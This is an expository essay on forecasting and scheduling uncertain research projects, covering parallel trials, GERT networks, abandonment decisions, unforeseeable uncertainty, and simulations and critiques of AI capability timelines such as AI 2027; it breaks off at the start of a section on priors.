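Two prototypes are cheaper and faster than one. The second prototype costs $10 million but saves $12 million by cutting the chance of being left with a poor design from 60% to 36%. Each further prototype saves less than the one before. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports that RAND's research found rapidly shrinking gains beyond three or four parallel trials.

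The most profitable number of trials depends on the odds of success. In one of Scherer's calculations, each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and success brings in $25,000 a year. If all the trials must run in one year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66% chance of success. If they can run in two yearly rounds, with the second only after the first fails, the best plan has up to 174 trials and an 83% chance of success, and the expected time rises from 1 year to 1.42. The second round increases profit substantially, but third and fourth rounds add little. Scherer assumes that the trials are independent, and warns that this may be false when one organisation runs them all and favours certain technical approaches.

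Parallel work is most useful when nobody can rank the routes reliably. Scherer notes that in the American atomic bomb project, five methods of producing fissionable material changed places in the ranking several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifugal separation, one of those that looked best in December 1941, proved too difficult, and the project cancelled its production plant eleven months later. Estimates can also improve slowly. Abernathy (1971), in *Some issues concerning the effectiveness of parallel strategies in R&D projects*, found that a fairly slow rate of learning best explained the choices and outcomes in 21 actual projects. If learning is that slow, managers who plan to drop the weaker route after a few months may have to pay for both for much longer.

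### Schedules for projects that may fail

When every step must succeed, overlapping the steps brings the payoff forward but risks spending money on steps that an earlier failure would have made unnecessary. Suppose two one-year tests each cost 1 and pass half the time, the project pays *V* if both pass, and money a year later is worth 10% less. Running the tests in series costs 1 now and, if the first passes, another 1 a year later, with a one-in-four chance of *V* after two years. Running them together costs 2 now, with the same chance of *V* after one year. The second approach is better only if *V* is above about 24.

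De Reyck and Leus (2008), in *R&D project scheduling when activities may fail*, solve this problem for whole projects. They look for the schedule with the highest expected net present value, which is the average payoff minus costs, discounted for time. Some activities must come before others, and the project ends if any activity fails. They show that the problem is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly would prove that P = NP. In their slides, Leus and De Reyck state that this holds even without discounting and with activities of equal length. If the activities can go in any order and there is no discounting or tight deadline, Mitten's sorting rule is enough. The required order makes the problem difficult because a quick, risky test may have to wait for a long, safe one.

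The algorithm uses branch and bound. It builds up possible orders piece by piece and drops any partial order that provably cannot lead to a better schedule than the best found so far. The running time depends strongly on how many activities already have a fixed order. The slides apply the method to a real drug project at a biotech company in Cambridge, England, with a 16.2% chance of success and a discount rate of 1% a month. Doing everything in series gave an expected value of about £10 million. Starting each activity as late as possible without delaying the launch, which overlaps many of them, gave about £13 million. The best schedule gave about £16 million.

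If only one activity needs to succeed, Leus and De Reyck show that planners can fix the best schedule in advance and follow it until something succeeds. Until then, they can learn only that activities have failed, and the schedule can already allow for that. They must still decide which activities to leave out, and this problem is NP-hard too when some activities must come before others. *An exact method for scheduling of the alternative technologies in R&D projects* gives a faster branch-and-bound algorithm for it.

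Many research projects need several things and have more than one way to get each. Coolen and colleagues model this by grouping activities into modules. The project succeeds only if every module does, and a module succeeds if any one of its activities does. In one of their example policies, a team that needs two attempts to complete the first module later makes only one attempt at the last module, while a team that completes the first module on its first attempt would make up to two. Coolen and colleagues prove that at least one optimal policy treats the two teams the same, because both have the same modules left to complete and what they have already spent doesn't affect the best choice.

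Creemers, De Reyck and Leus (2015), in *Project planning with alternative technologies in uncertain environments*, combine alternative technologies with random durations. They use dynamic programming, as in the example project's calculation above, to find which alternatives to explore and when, and study how variable durations affect the project's value. More variable durations could raise or lower that value, because they bring the earliest finish forward when any one of several parallel routes is enough, but push the latest finish back when all the routes must finish.

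### When to give up

Whether a team should keep trying depends on how the odds change after each failure. Suppose success is worth ten years of work and an attempt takes a year, so an attempt is worth making if its chance of success is above 10%. With constant odds of 30%, the team should keep trying until it succeeds. In the feasibility model from the previous section, the chances for successive attempts are 30%, 17% and 8%, so the team should stop after two failures. If success were worth twenty years, the team should stop after three.

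If the chance of success rises with practice, the team may have to look beyond the next attempt when deciding whether to start. When success is worth three years, a first attempt with a 30% chance isn't worth making on its own. But if each further attempt adds ten percentage points, planning up to five attempts gains about half a year on average, after subtracting the time they take.

In these examples, a team that stops gets nothing, but usually it can look for another project. *When to Abandon a Research Project and Search for a New One* (McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler, 2018) examines how long to persist when searching for a new project is the only alternative. Their summary in INSEAD Knowledge, *When to Abandon an Unresolved Project*, reports that the best time to abandon a project barely depends on its probability of success if that probability is below about 50%. The best time depends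 mainly on how quickly new projects turn up and how quickly successful ones succeed.

A simplified model shows why. Each project can succeed with probability *p*. If it can, success takes an exponentially distributed time with mean *m*, and if it can't, the team never finds out. Finding a new project takes time *s*, and the team abandons each one after time *T*. The expected time per success is then

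*m* + [*s* + (1 − *p*)*T*] / [*p*(1 − *e*^(−*T*/*m*))].

The *p* in the denominator multiplies the result by the same factor for every *T*, so it has no effect on which *T* is best. Intuitively, a low chance of success makes the current project less attractive, but it makes the replacement less attractive too. The best *T* satisfies

*e*ˣ − 1 − *x* = (*s*/*m*) / (1 − *p*), where *x* = *T*/*m*.

Here *p* appears only in 1 − *p*, which falls from 0.99 to 0.5 as *p* rises from 1% to 50%. The table assumes that success takes 12 months on average when it is possible, and that finding a new project takes three months.

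| Chance that a project can succeed | Best time to abandon it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7.6 months |
| 10% | 8.0 months |
| 30% | 8.9 months |
| 50% | 10.3 months |
| 80% | 15.0 months |
| 90% | 19.6 months |

The time it takes to find a new project matters much more. For projects with a 10% chance of success, the best time to abandon is after 4.8 months if the search takes a month, and after 14.4 months if it takes a year.

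*The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (2026) models a similar choice for a researcher who can tell what a project could be worth before developing it. The researcher values each unit of time at *λ*, the average payoff per unit of time under the best policy. The researcher gives a project that could be worth *v* the time *t* that maximises the surplus *v* · *u*(*t*) − *λt*, where *u*(*t*) is the share of that worth realised after time *t*, and abandons the project if no *t* makes the surplus positive. At the right *λ*, the expected surplus from a new project equals the cost of finding it. If new projects become easier to find, *λ* rises, so the researcher abandons more of them and spends less time on the rest.

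McCardle and colleagues' advice therefore suits a team that can keep finding new projects about as promising as the current one. The team in the example project has only route B to fall back on, so its decision to continue after A fails depends heavily on B's chance of success. If that chance is still 40%, B is worth trying when success is worth more than five years of work. If the two routes share a premise and A's failure lowers B's chance to 13%, success must be worth more than fifteen years of work.

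## Where the numbers come from and how well the models have predicted

The decision to start route B depends on whether B's chance of success after A fails is 40% or 13%. The network can't supply that number, so the planner has to take it from records of similar projects or from someone's judgement. Neither source is exact, so it helps to know first how much an error matters.

### What an error of ten points does

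The example project has a 58.8% chance of success within three years. In each row below, ten percentage points of probability move from one outcome of a step to another, and the rest of the network stays the same.

| Ten points moved | Success within three years | Change in points | Success at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A: from "unworkable" to success | 70.4% | +11.6 | 80% |
| Route A: from fixable failure to success | 67.6% | +8.8 | 74% |
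| Route B: from failure to success | 61.8% | +3.0 | 75% |
| Route A: from "unworkable" to fixable failure | 60.5% | +1.7 | 76% |
| Route A: from fixable failure to "unworkable" | 57.7% | −1.1 | 66% |
| Route B: from success to failure | 55.8% | −3.0 | 65% |
| Route A: from success to "unworkable" | 47.2% | −11.6 | 60% |
| Route A: from success to fixable failure | 47.0% | −11.8 | 64% |

With a three-year deadline, route A's chance of success matters about four times as much as route B's, because B can deliver in time only if A proves unworkable in the first year. The split between fixable and unworkable failures hardly matters, because after one failed year a team has a 42% chance of success in the remaining two years if it retries A and a 40% chance if it switches to B.

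Several estimates can also be wrong at once. If route A's chance of success is ten points lower and its chance of proving unworkable is ten points higher, and route B's chance of success is ten points lower, the project's chance of success within three years falls to 43%. If all three errors go the other way, it rises to 72%. Two experts whose estimates are all within ten points of the planner's could therefore disagree about whether the project will probably succeed in time.

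Taylor and Moore report that GERT networks are generally more sensitive to branch probabilities than to durations. This is true of the example project's chance of ever succeeding, which doesn't depend on durations, but it can be false when there is a deadline. If every step takes 10% longer, the third attempt at route A and the switch to route B both finish after 3.3 years, and the chance of success within three years drops from 59% to 42%. Much of that drop comes from treating the durations as fixed. With exponentially distributed durations, the same delay lowers the chance only from 51% to 49%.

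### Counting what happened to similar projects

The most direct source of branch probabilities is a count of how earlier attempts ended. To estimate a 30% chance to within ten percentage points either way, a planner needs records of about eighty comparable attempts. Drug development suits this method because drugs go through the same phases of trials in the same order, and the share that passes each phase gives a branch probability. The project's chance of success is the product of these probabilities. The drug project that Leus and De Reyck scheduled had a 16.2% chance of success. Three phases with chances of 60%, 45% and 60%, invented here for illustration, would give that figure. If each phase's chance were ten percentage points lower, the project's chance would be 8.75%, little more than half as much.

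Records of research often leave out abandoned projects. *Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2018) uses an archive that includes them, kept by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet and stores every version of every proposal. These are engineering proposals, not scientific papers, and they succeed when the community reaches a rough consensus to publish them, but authors revise and abandon them much as researchers do other projects. To avoid counting unfinished work, Ganglmair and colleagues dropped proposals that were still active and those begun in or after 2010.

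Of 16,091 proposals, 24% ended in publication and almost 40% never got a second version. Proposals that reached a fifth version had a less than 10% chance of abandonment at each further step. A planner who assumed the same chance of abandonment at every version would miss this pattern.

The 24% also depends on which proposals the planner counts. Working groups, which the organisation sets up to solve a particular problem, published 56% of the proposals initially submitted to them. For all other proposals, the rate works out to about 14%. Which of these two categories a planner puts a new proposal in affects the estimate more than sampling error does in a sample of this size.

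Ganglmair and colleagues then fitted a version of the feasibility model from the section on failed attempts. In this version, a breakthrough means reaching consensus, and a good proposal is one that can reach it. They estimate that about 60% of proposals are good and that each revision of a good one has a 17% chance of reaching consensus. After five revisions without consensus, a team should put the chance that its proposal is good at 37%, down from 60%.

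According to these estimates, only about a third of the good proposals were published. Teams abandoned the rest before finding out that they were good. The 24% therefore depends on the teams' persistence as well as the quality of their ideas. By the same estimates, a team that committed to ten revisions would have about a 51% chance of a breakthrough. Records in general show only what happened under the policy that past teams followed, but a planner comparing policies also needs to know what would have happened under others.

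Nobody observed which abandoned proposals were good, so the 60% and the 17% come partly from the model. Ganglmair and colleagues prove for a two-period version that the same counts of published and abandoned proposals fit many breakthrough rates, each with its own share of good ideas and revision costs. Choosing one rate takes further assumptions.

### Learning the network itself from data

The planner can also use records to draw the network. Cohen (2023), in *Data-driven project planning*, starts from a log that lists each past project's activities and their dates. Suppose it covers 100 projects, which all begin with activity *a* and end with activity *e*. In between, 45 do *b* and then *c*, 53 do *c* and then *b*, and two do only *d*. An algorithm first separates *a* and *e* from the rest of the log. Since no project combines *d* with *b* or *c*, it then draws an exclusive choice between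 *d* and the other two activities. Since *b* and *c* occur in both orders, it draws them in parallel. The counts give the branch probabilities, 98% for *b* and *c* and 2% for *d*.

The last step is a guess, because two jobs that can happen in either order may not be able to happen at the same time, for example if both need the same room. Cohen's method leaves limits on staff and equipment to a later stage, when the planner schedules the chosen version.

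Cohen applied the method to records of apartment finishing and house building. The network for apartments allowed 16 variations. The network learned from many houses reduced one house's planned duration from 241 days to 178 (26%), because some jobs planned one after another could overlap. The 178 days was calculated from the same planned durations, without limits on staff. No builder followed the new plan, so the study doesn't show that the house could have been built in that time.

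Planners could know in advance which way some branches in the apartment network would go. In a decision tree fitted to the same records, the choice between floor infills and sprayed insulation depended on whether the apartment was on the ground floor. If a fifth of past apartments had been on the ground floor, a simple count would give the ground-floor branch a probability of 20%, even though the planner knows which floor each apartment is on. Research teams, too, may be able to check before they start some of what looks like chance in the records.

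The method needs an organisation that repeats similar projects and keeps good logs. Cohen knew of only one public database with the necessary information, and suggested building others, including one for drug development. Cohen also lets the planner delete rare paths. In the invented log, a 5% threshold removes activity *d*. Deleting rare paths simplifies the plan for a builder, but in research a rare path may be the one that works.

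### Expert estimates and the published GERT studies

For a project without close predecessors, the planner has to ask people for estimates. Taylor and Moore do this in a model of a generic research project, simplified from a model for several teams and projects that they published in *Management Science* in 1977. They give the research stage an 80% probability of following the problem definition and a duration of at least 60 days, most likely 100 and at most 120. Each time the stage occurs, it costs $2,000 plus $300 a day. They use PERT's three-estimate distribution because, they say, estimates for such projects tend to be subjective.

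They simulated the network 1,000 times.

| Outcome | Probability | Mean time | Longest time | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful completion | 0.745 | 419 days | 1,514 days | $473,000 |
| Washout (no solution exists) | 0.255 | 182 days | 676 days | $195,000 |

Taylor and Moore use these results to suggest a contract price of $900,000, which they say gives a reasonable chance of profit because a successful project has a 7% chance of costing $700,000 or more. They also write that a project that washes out has a 96% chance of costing at least $350,000. This can't be right, because the average washout would then cost at least $336,000, and their own table gives $195,000. They probably meant "at most".

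The project is generic, so there is no actual outcome to compare with the forecast. One outcome would show little anyway, because a 74.5% chance of success is compatible with either success or failure. A firm could test the model only by making such forecasts for many projects and checking whether about three quarters of them succeeded. Taylor and Moore list what they call effective applications of GERT to product planning, market research, quality control and a PhD programme, some of them their own work, but they do not compare forecast with result for any of these.

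Helgerson (1977), in *Graphical Evaluation and Review Technique (GERT)*, recommended the method to managers of American weapons programmes and predicted that GERT, or something close to it, would soon begin to spread among them. Helgerson gives a reason for drawing networks that holds even if the forecasts are inaccurate. Managers have to define a project's main activities and how they relate, and often discover connections they had missed. This may be the most reliable benefit of a network with guessed numbers, but it doesn't make the percentages trustworthy.

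### Simulations of AI milestones

Unlike the GERT examples, a recent series of AI forecasts has dated predictions, a detailed public critique and some early results. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of rapid AI progress. The team later added that 2027 had been their most likely year for AI of general human ability, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Two accompanying simulations estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply.

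The first simulation extends a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon here is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes and estimated how quickly it would double and how long a superhuman coder's horizon would have to be. One forecaster set this threshold at ten years of work and another at a month and a half. The second simulation starts when AI systems match the best humans on a set of research engineering tasks, extends the horizon from there, and adds five further gaps of uncertain length. Both simulations also let AI speed up AI research.

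In network terms, these are chains of milestones, like a PERT chart, with only the dates uncertain. The only branch is the shape of the trend, which the computer samples once per run, as it would a hidden premise.

#### The critique and the reply

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The most serious objection concerns the faster of the two main trends, to which the forecasters gave a probability of about 40%. In it, the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

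4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035. The forecasters had also fixed the 10% at a single value, although it was among the numbers that mattered most.

titotal then ran the assumed speed-up backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools made it only 3–30% faster. In the second simulation, the forecasters had fitted a curve to scores on the research engineering tasks, but the code didn't use it. They had entered the date themselves, and one gave a range from September 2025 to January 2031 where the curve gave early 2026 to early 2027. Finally, titotal fitted two curves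 with three parameters each to METR's 11 data points. They fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one predicted an infinite time horizon and the other a few months.

The forecasters replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They conceded "a few outright errors" and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Fixing a bug in the speed-up calculation moved the median by about nine months. Together, the corrections and improvements moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 in the first simulation with forecaster Eli Lifland's settings. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

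They kept the faster trend and now think it deserved more weight. They argue that an AI system better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and that a trend can reach infinity in finite time only by speeding up. This supports some acceleration but not a particular rate, and the rate determines the date. They also argue that people have to make decisions that depend on such dates, and that a flawed model together with intuition is better than intuition alone. That is reasonable as long as readers know how much the result can change.

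#### How far the dates moved

The group replaced both simulations in December 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier models, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the group's new model and finds that changing one of them, which sets whether growth in the time horizon speeds up, can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

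METR's alternative has eight parameters and does not use time horizons. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is 2032. The two parameters that matter most, when each is varied alone, are how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how much more capable AI must become to automate a further share of the work. Thomas Kwa, who built the model, calls the inputs educated guesses and says that testing the model on earlier years is probably not feasible because AI automated very little research before 2025.

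In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a simple model based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate until companies would rather dismiss their human engineers than stop using AI for coding. They call this milestone the automated coder. If uplift is now *u* and must reach *U*, with a doubling time of *T* months, the wait is

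*T* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)].

Kokotajlo's medians are *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *T* = 5, which give 21 months, or May 2028.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift needed is 32 instead of 20 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months instead of 5 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.04 instead of 2 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |

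Kokotajlo treats the figure in the last row as roughly a lower bound. It comes from a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. A survey of staff at the AI company Anthropic gave an average of 4, though staff probably overestimate the help they get. Measurements and expert judgement thus disagree about the current uplift.

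The AI Futures Project has moved its published dates both earlier and later. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the first move to earlier dates. The rows cover different milestones, so only those for the same milestone can be compared.

| When | Milestone and forecaster | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder, first simulation, Lifland's settings | August 2027 |
| The same simulation, corrected | Superhuman coder, Lifland's settings | November 2029 |
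| Around the turn of 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, all the forecasters | Likely in 2027 |

In August 2026, Lifland's median for the automated coder was January 2030, more than two years after Kokotajlo's, with a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. The forecasters adjust the simulation's results. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Halstead lowered the simulation's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, to allow for factors the model leaves out. All these dates assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so none of the branches includes a deliberate slowdown.

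In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario with actual events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised this estimate to about 75%. This comparison tests the scenario's speed, but not the probabilities that the simulations attached to each date.

The November update was a harder test. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone, five months ahead of the original scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this a less than 4% chance.

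To update the forecast, they kept only the simulated runs that matched the new estimate. A planner can do the same with any network. If the example project has no success after one year, the planner discards the 30% of runs that had succeeded by then, and the chance of eventual success among the rest is 0.40 / 0.70 = 57%. For the AI model, the remaining runs gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. But these runs come from the edge of what the forecasters had thought plausible, where they had the least reason to check the assumptions. Requiring the runs to match a second estimate, a factor of 1.2 in May, moved the date later again. Lifland and colleagues also tried simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028,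 but they could not firmly conclude why the model had been wrong.

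## Routes that nobody has drawn

The AI Futures Project could update its model on unexpectedly fast progress only because a few simulated runs had included it. If the model had omitted that outcome, no run would have matched the new estimate.

A branching network has the same limit. In the example project, the probabilities of the three listed outcomes of an attempt at route A add up to one. Any other outcome has a probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise it.

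The network understates the project's chance of eventual success if the planner overlooks an approach that would work, and overstates it if the planner overlooks an obstacle. For example, if there is a 20% chance of an unlisted obstacle that would defeat both routes, the example project's chance of success is 56% instead of 70%. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

De Meyer, Loch and Pich (2006), in *Management of novel projects under conditions of high uncertainty*, describe a plant where most of the obstacles had been overlooked. The Circored project was the first to turn iron ore into briquettes with hot hydrogen. Its owners had tested the process in a laboratory prototype and drawn up detailed lists of risks, with an estimated impact and a response for each. The start-up began well in February 1999, but then one problem followed another. Most of these problems were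 not on the lists, and few of the listed ones occurred. Each time, the staff spent days cooling the plant and removing the explosive hydrogen before they could make a change. They succeeded in March 2001, after the owners had replaced the project's leaders.

The same paper includes an example of an overlooked route. Ihrpreis.de, a German company founded in 1999, let consumers name their own price for goods. By the summer of 2001, its most promising product was a ticket search engine for travel agents. An investor compared the change to a sausage factory moving into fighter planes.

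### What a planner has to know in advance

Pich, Loch and De Meyer (2002), in *On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management*, give a formal account of this limit. They treat a project as a payoff function, Π(*ω*′, *A*). Here *A* is the network of activities that the team carries out, and *ω*′ is the state of the world in which the project ends. The state includes everything that might matter, from the difficulty of the technology to the intentions of competitors. The true relations of cause and effect, *M*, lead from the starting state *ω* to the final one:

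*ω*′ = *M*(*ω*, *A*).

A team that knew the state of the world, *ω*, and the causal model, *M*, and could do the calculation, would pick the activities with the highest payoff. Real teams describe the world in terms of events, each of which covers many possible states, and they have only an approximate causal model, *M̂*.

The team's description is payoff adequate if any two states *ω*₁ and *ω*₂ within the same basic event, the finest that the team distinguishes, have the same payoff whatever the team does:

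Π(*ω*₁, *A*) = Π(*ω*₂, *A*) for every *A*.

A finer description would then not improve any decision. The causal model is transition adequate if the true result is among the results the model allows, meaning that *M*(*ω*, *A*) belongs to *M̂*(*X*, *A*) for every state *ω* in an event *X* and every *A*.

Suppose the goal of the example project is a new catalyst, and the team describes each state only by whether each route's chemistry works. If a catalyst from route A works in dry gas but not in damp gas, two states with the same description have different payoffs, so the description is not payoff adequate. If an attempt at route A can also wreck the reactor that route B needs, and the network omits that outcome, the causal model is not transition adequate.

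Pich and colleagues argue that the classic planning methods assume both kinds of adequacy. Even GERT and decision trees do. They let the team follow a policy, but the planner must have foreseen every result the policy responds to. Pich and colleagues call all of these methods instructionism, since the planner works out the actions, or the rules for choosing them, beforehand.

Within its assumptions, instructionism lets us calculate the value of information exactly, but not for results that nobody has imagined. Pich and colleagues define this value as the expected payoff of the best policy minus that of the best fixed plan. If success in the example project is worth ten years of work, the best fixed plan is one attempt at each route regardless of the results. That plan takes three years and has a 58% chance of success, so it is worth 2.8 years. The best policy is worth 4.33 years, so being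 able to respond to results is worth about a year and a half.

Planning can also fail because there are too many foreseeable combinations. At Ladera Ranch, a California building project that moved millions of cubic yards of earth, the team didn't know the moisture and soil type at each location, and every cut affected the others. Two possible moisture levels and three possible soil types at each of ten locations would give about 60 million combinations. The team therefore met weekly to replan as it dug. This is still instructionism, because a faster planner with the same knowledge could have written every contingency plan in advance. Occasionally, though, the team found something outside its model, such as prehistoric ruins or a rare species, and had to rethink the project.

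### Learning and parallel trials

Pich and colleagues identify two alternatives for teams whose information is inadequate. The first is learning, in which the team watches for signals that conflict with its model, changes the model, and makes a new plan. This differs from updating the odds on a listed route because the list itself changes. The second is selectionism, in which the team pursues several candidate solutions and keeps the best one once the results are in. The calculated value of parallel work in the example project depended on known odds for each route, whereas a selectionist team runs its trials because it can't calculate those odds.

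Learning suits a team with expensive trials and no great hurry, whereas parallel trials suit a team that needs an answer soon and finds it hard to learn from results. Pich and colleagues also point out that managers can reduce the uncertainty by redefining the project, for example by using a proven technology. They cite evolution as evidence that no other basic strategy exists, since some species follow fixed genetic rules, some learn and some produce many varied offspring. The analogy is suggestive, but it can't rule out strategies that only people can use, such as asking an outsider what they have missed.

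Sommer and Loch's *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty* (2004) compares the two strategies in a simulation. It models problem solving as a search on a rugged landscape, where each point is a combination of design choices and its height is the payoff. The more the choices affect one another, the more separate peaks there are, and a team that only makes small improvements can get stuck on a low one. Parallel trials help by starting from different points, so the best number of trials normally rises with complexity.

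Sommer and Loch found that unforeseeable uncertainty can reverse this result. The best number of trials may fall as complexity grows, because factors nobody has noticed make the trials less informative. They also found that trial-and-error learning is better than parallel trials if the team faces unforeseeable uncertainty and can't test its candidates in realistic conditions.

Suppose a laboratory tests three catalysts in dry gas, where they score 8, 6 and 5, and nobody has considered the effect of damp. If damp lowers each score by three points, the scores in use are 5, 3 and 2, and the team has still chosen the best catalyst. If damp interacts with the design and lowers the scores by six, two and zero points, they become 2, 4 and 5, and the catalyst that scored highest in the laboratory is the worst in use. In the second case, testing a fourth catalyst would do little good, because the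 team would still be choosing by a misleading score. De Meyer and colleagues conclude that a team in this position may have to learn more before it starts parallel trials.

The field evidence broadly agrees. Sommer, Loch and Dong (2009), in *Managing Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty in Startup Companies*, studied 58 startups in Shanghai.

| Unforeseeable uncertainty | Complexity | Most promising approach |
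|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Ordinary risk planning |
| High | Not also high | Trial-and-error learning |
| High | High | Parallel trials, if the choice can wait until the market has tested them |

The condition in the last row matches the simulation, where parallel trials did worse when the tests were unrealistic. But 58 companies is a small sample to divide among several situations, and startups that chose a suitable approach may have been better managed in other ways. A startup also learns from its market within months, while a research team may have no comparable test.

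Large research projects can combine trial and error with parallel trials. Lenfle and Loch, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020), write that the Manhattan Project and the first ballistic missile projects both did so. Polaris, the missile programme for which the US Navy developed PERT, was different. According to Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil's *When Project Management Meets Design Theory* (2016), its managers concentrated on controlling the design process, while those of the Manhattan Project explored different solutions at the same time to deal with unforeseeable uncertainty. If so, PERT came from an unusually favourable case, a radical project whose managers could list the work in advance.

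### A branch for "some other route"

A defender of networks can reply that the planner can draw a route without naming it, by adding a branch labelled "some other route" with its own probability and duration. The total probability then includes approaches that nobody has thought of yet.

In the example project, route B's failure ends the project in 30% of runs. Suppose the team instead starts searching for a new approach. New routes arrive at random, at an average rate of *λ* per year of searching. Each takes two years to try and succeeds 40% of the time, like route B, and if it fails the team searches again. On average the team needs 1/0.4 = 2.5 new routes, and each takes 1/*λ* years to find and two years to try. Routes A and B take 2.67 years on average, so the mean time to success is

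2.67 + 0.3 × 2.5 × (1/*λ* + 2).

| New routes per year of searching | Mean time to success | Success within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.7 years | 68% | 83% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 19 years | 68% | 72% | 77% |
| 0.005 | 154 years | 68% | 70% | 71% |

In all three rows the project succeeds eventually, so the new branch raises the chance of success from 70% to 100%. It doesn't change the chance of meeting a five-year deadline, because a team can't start searching until the end of year three, and even a route found immediately would succeed only at the end of year five. For longer deadlines, the rate matters a great deal, and the network doesn't determine it.

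The team's own history is a poor guide to how quickly it will find new routes. If the researchers thought of routes A and B in their first year, the rate was two a year, but these were probably the most obvious ideas. Searching provides better evidence, though slowly. A team that searched for two years would find nothing in 37% of cases if the true rate were 0.5 routes a year, and in 90% of cases if it were 0.05. A planner who began with even odds on the two rates and saw no new route in those two years would then put a 71% probability on the lower rate.

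If a planner allows even a 1% chance that the rate is zero because no other route exists, the project's mean duration is infinite, since some runs never end. The chance of success by a given date barely changes, so it is the better figure to report.

The same device works for overlooked obstacles. The Circored planners could have drawn a loop labelled "another problem appears". If each repair had a 90% chance of revealing another problem, the planners would have expected nine more problems on average after the first, or nineteen if the chance were 95%. Again, a small change in an unknown probability doubles the predicted delay.

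Even with the right rate, the new branch would mainly improve the forecast. A team can't order equipment for a route it hasn't thought of, or check whether that route shares a weakness with A and B. But the branch can still affect how long the team should persist with its current routes. In Wu's model, when the difficulty of the problem is known, the best amount of effort to spend on each approach rises with the effort needed to think of a new one. By the same logic, a team that expects new routes to be rare should be slower to give up on A. However, Wu assumes that the researcher can always produce another approach with the same chance of being valid, which is the assumption most in doubt when a field runs short of ideas.

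### Forecasting without a map of routes

If the result depends on a rate that the network doesn't contain, the planner might forecast the goal directly and leave out the routes. Several methods do this with the effort already spent as almost their only input.

#### A constant chance per year

The simplest approach is to assume the same chance of success every year. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates how long conjectures listed on Wikipedia take to resolve. The estimate includes conjectures that are still open, since each shows that a solution takes at least a certain time. The results closely fit a constant rate, with half of all conjectures still open after 117 years. This is a chance of about 0.6% per year, or 6% over ten years.

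The data cover only conjectures that people remember, and Bergal lists ways this could distort the rate. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, and a conjecture may be famous because it is hard. The steady rate is also surprising, because if the easy conjectures were solved first, the rest should be solved more slowly. Mathematics may have gained enough people and methods over the centuries to offset this. In that case the rate describes the history of the field, and a planner can't assume it applies to one problem with a fixed team.

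#### A falling chance

Someone who doesn't know the yearly chance of success can estimate it from the number of failed years. Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every chance between zero and one as equally likely. After *n* failed years, the estimated chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2).

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies this rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. Counting 64 failed years from 1956, when AI research began as a field, gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. The ten-year figure becomes 83% if a trial is defined as two years instead of one, and 99% if it is defined as a month, although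 nothing about the research has changed.

#### A prior spread evenly over orders of magnitude

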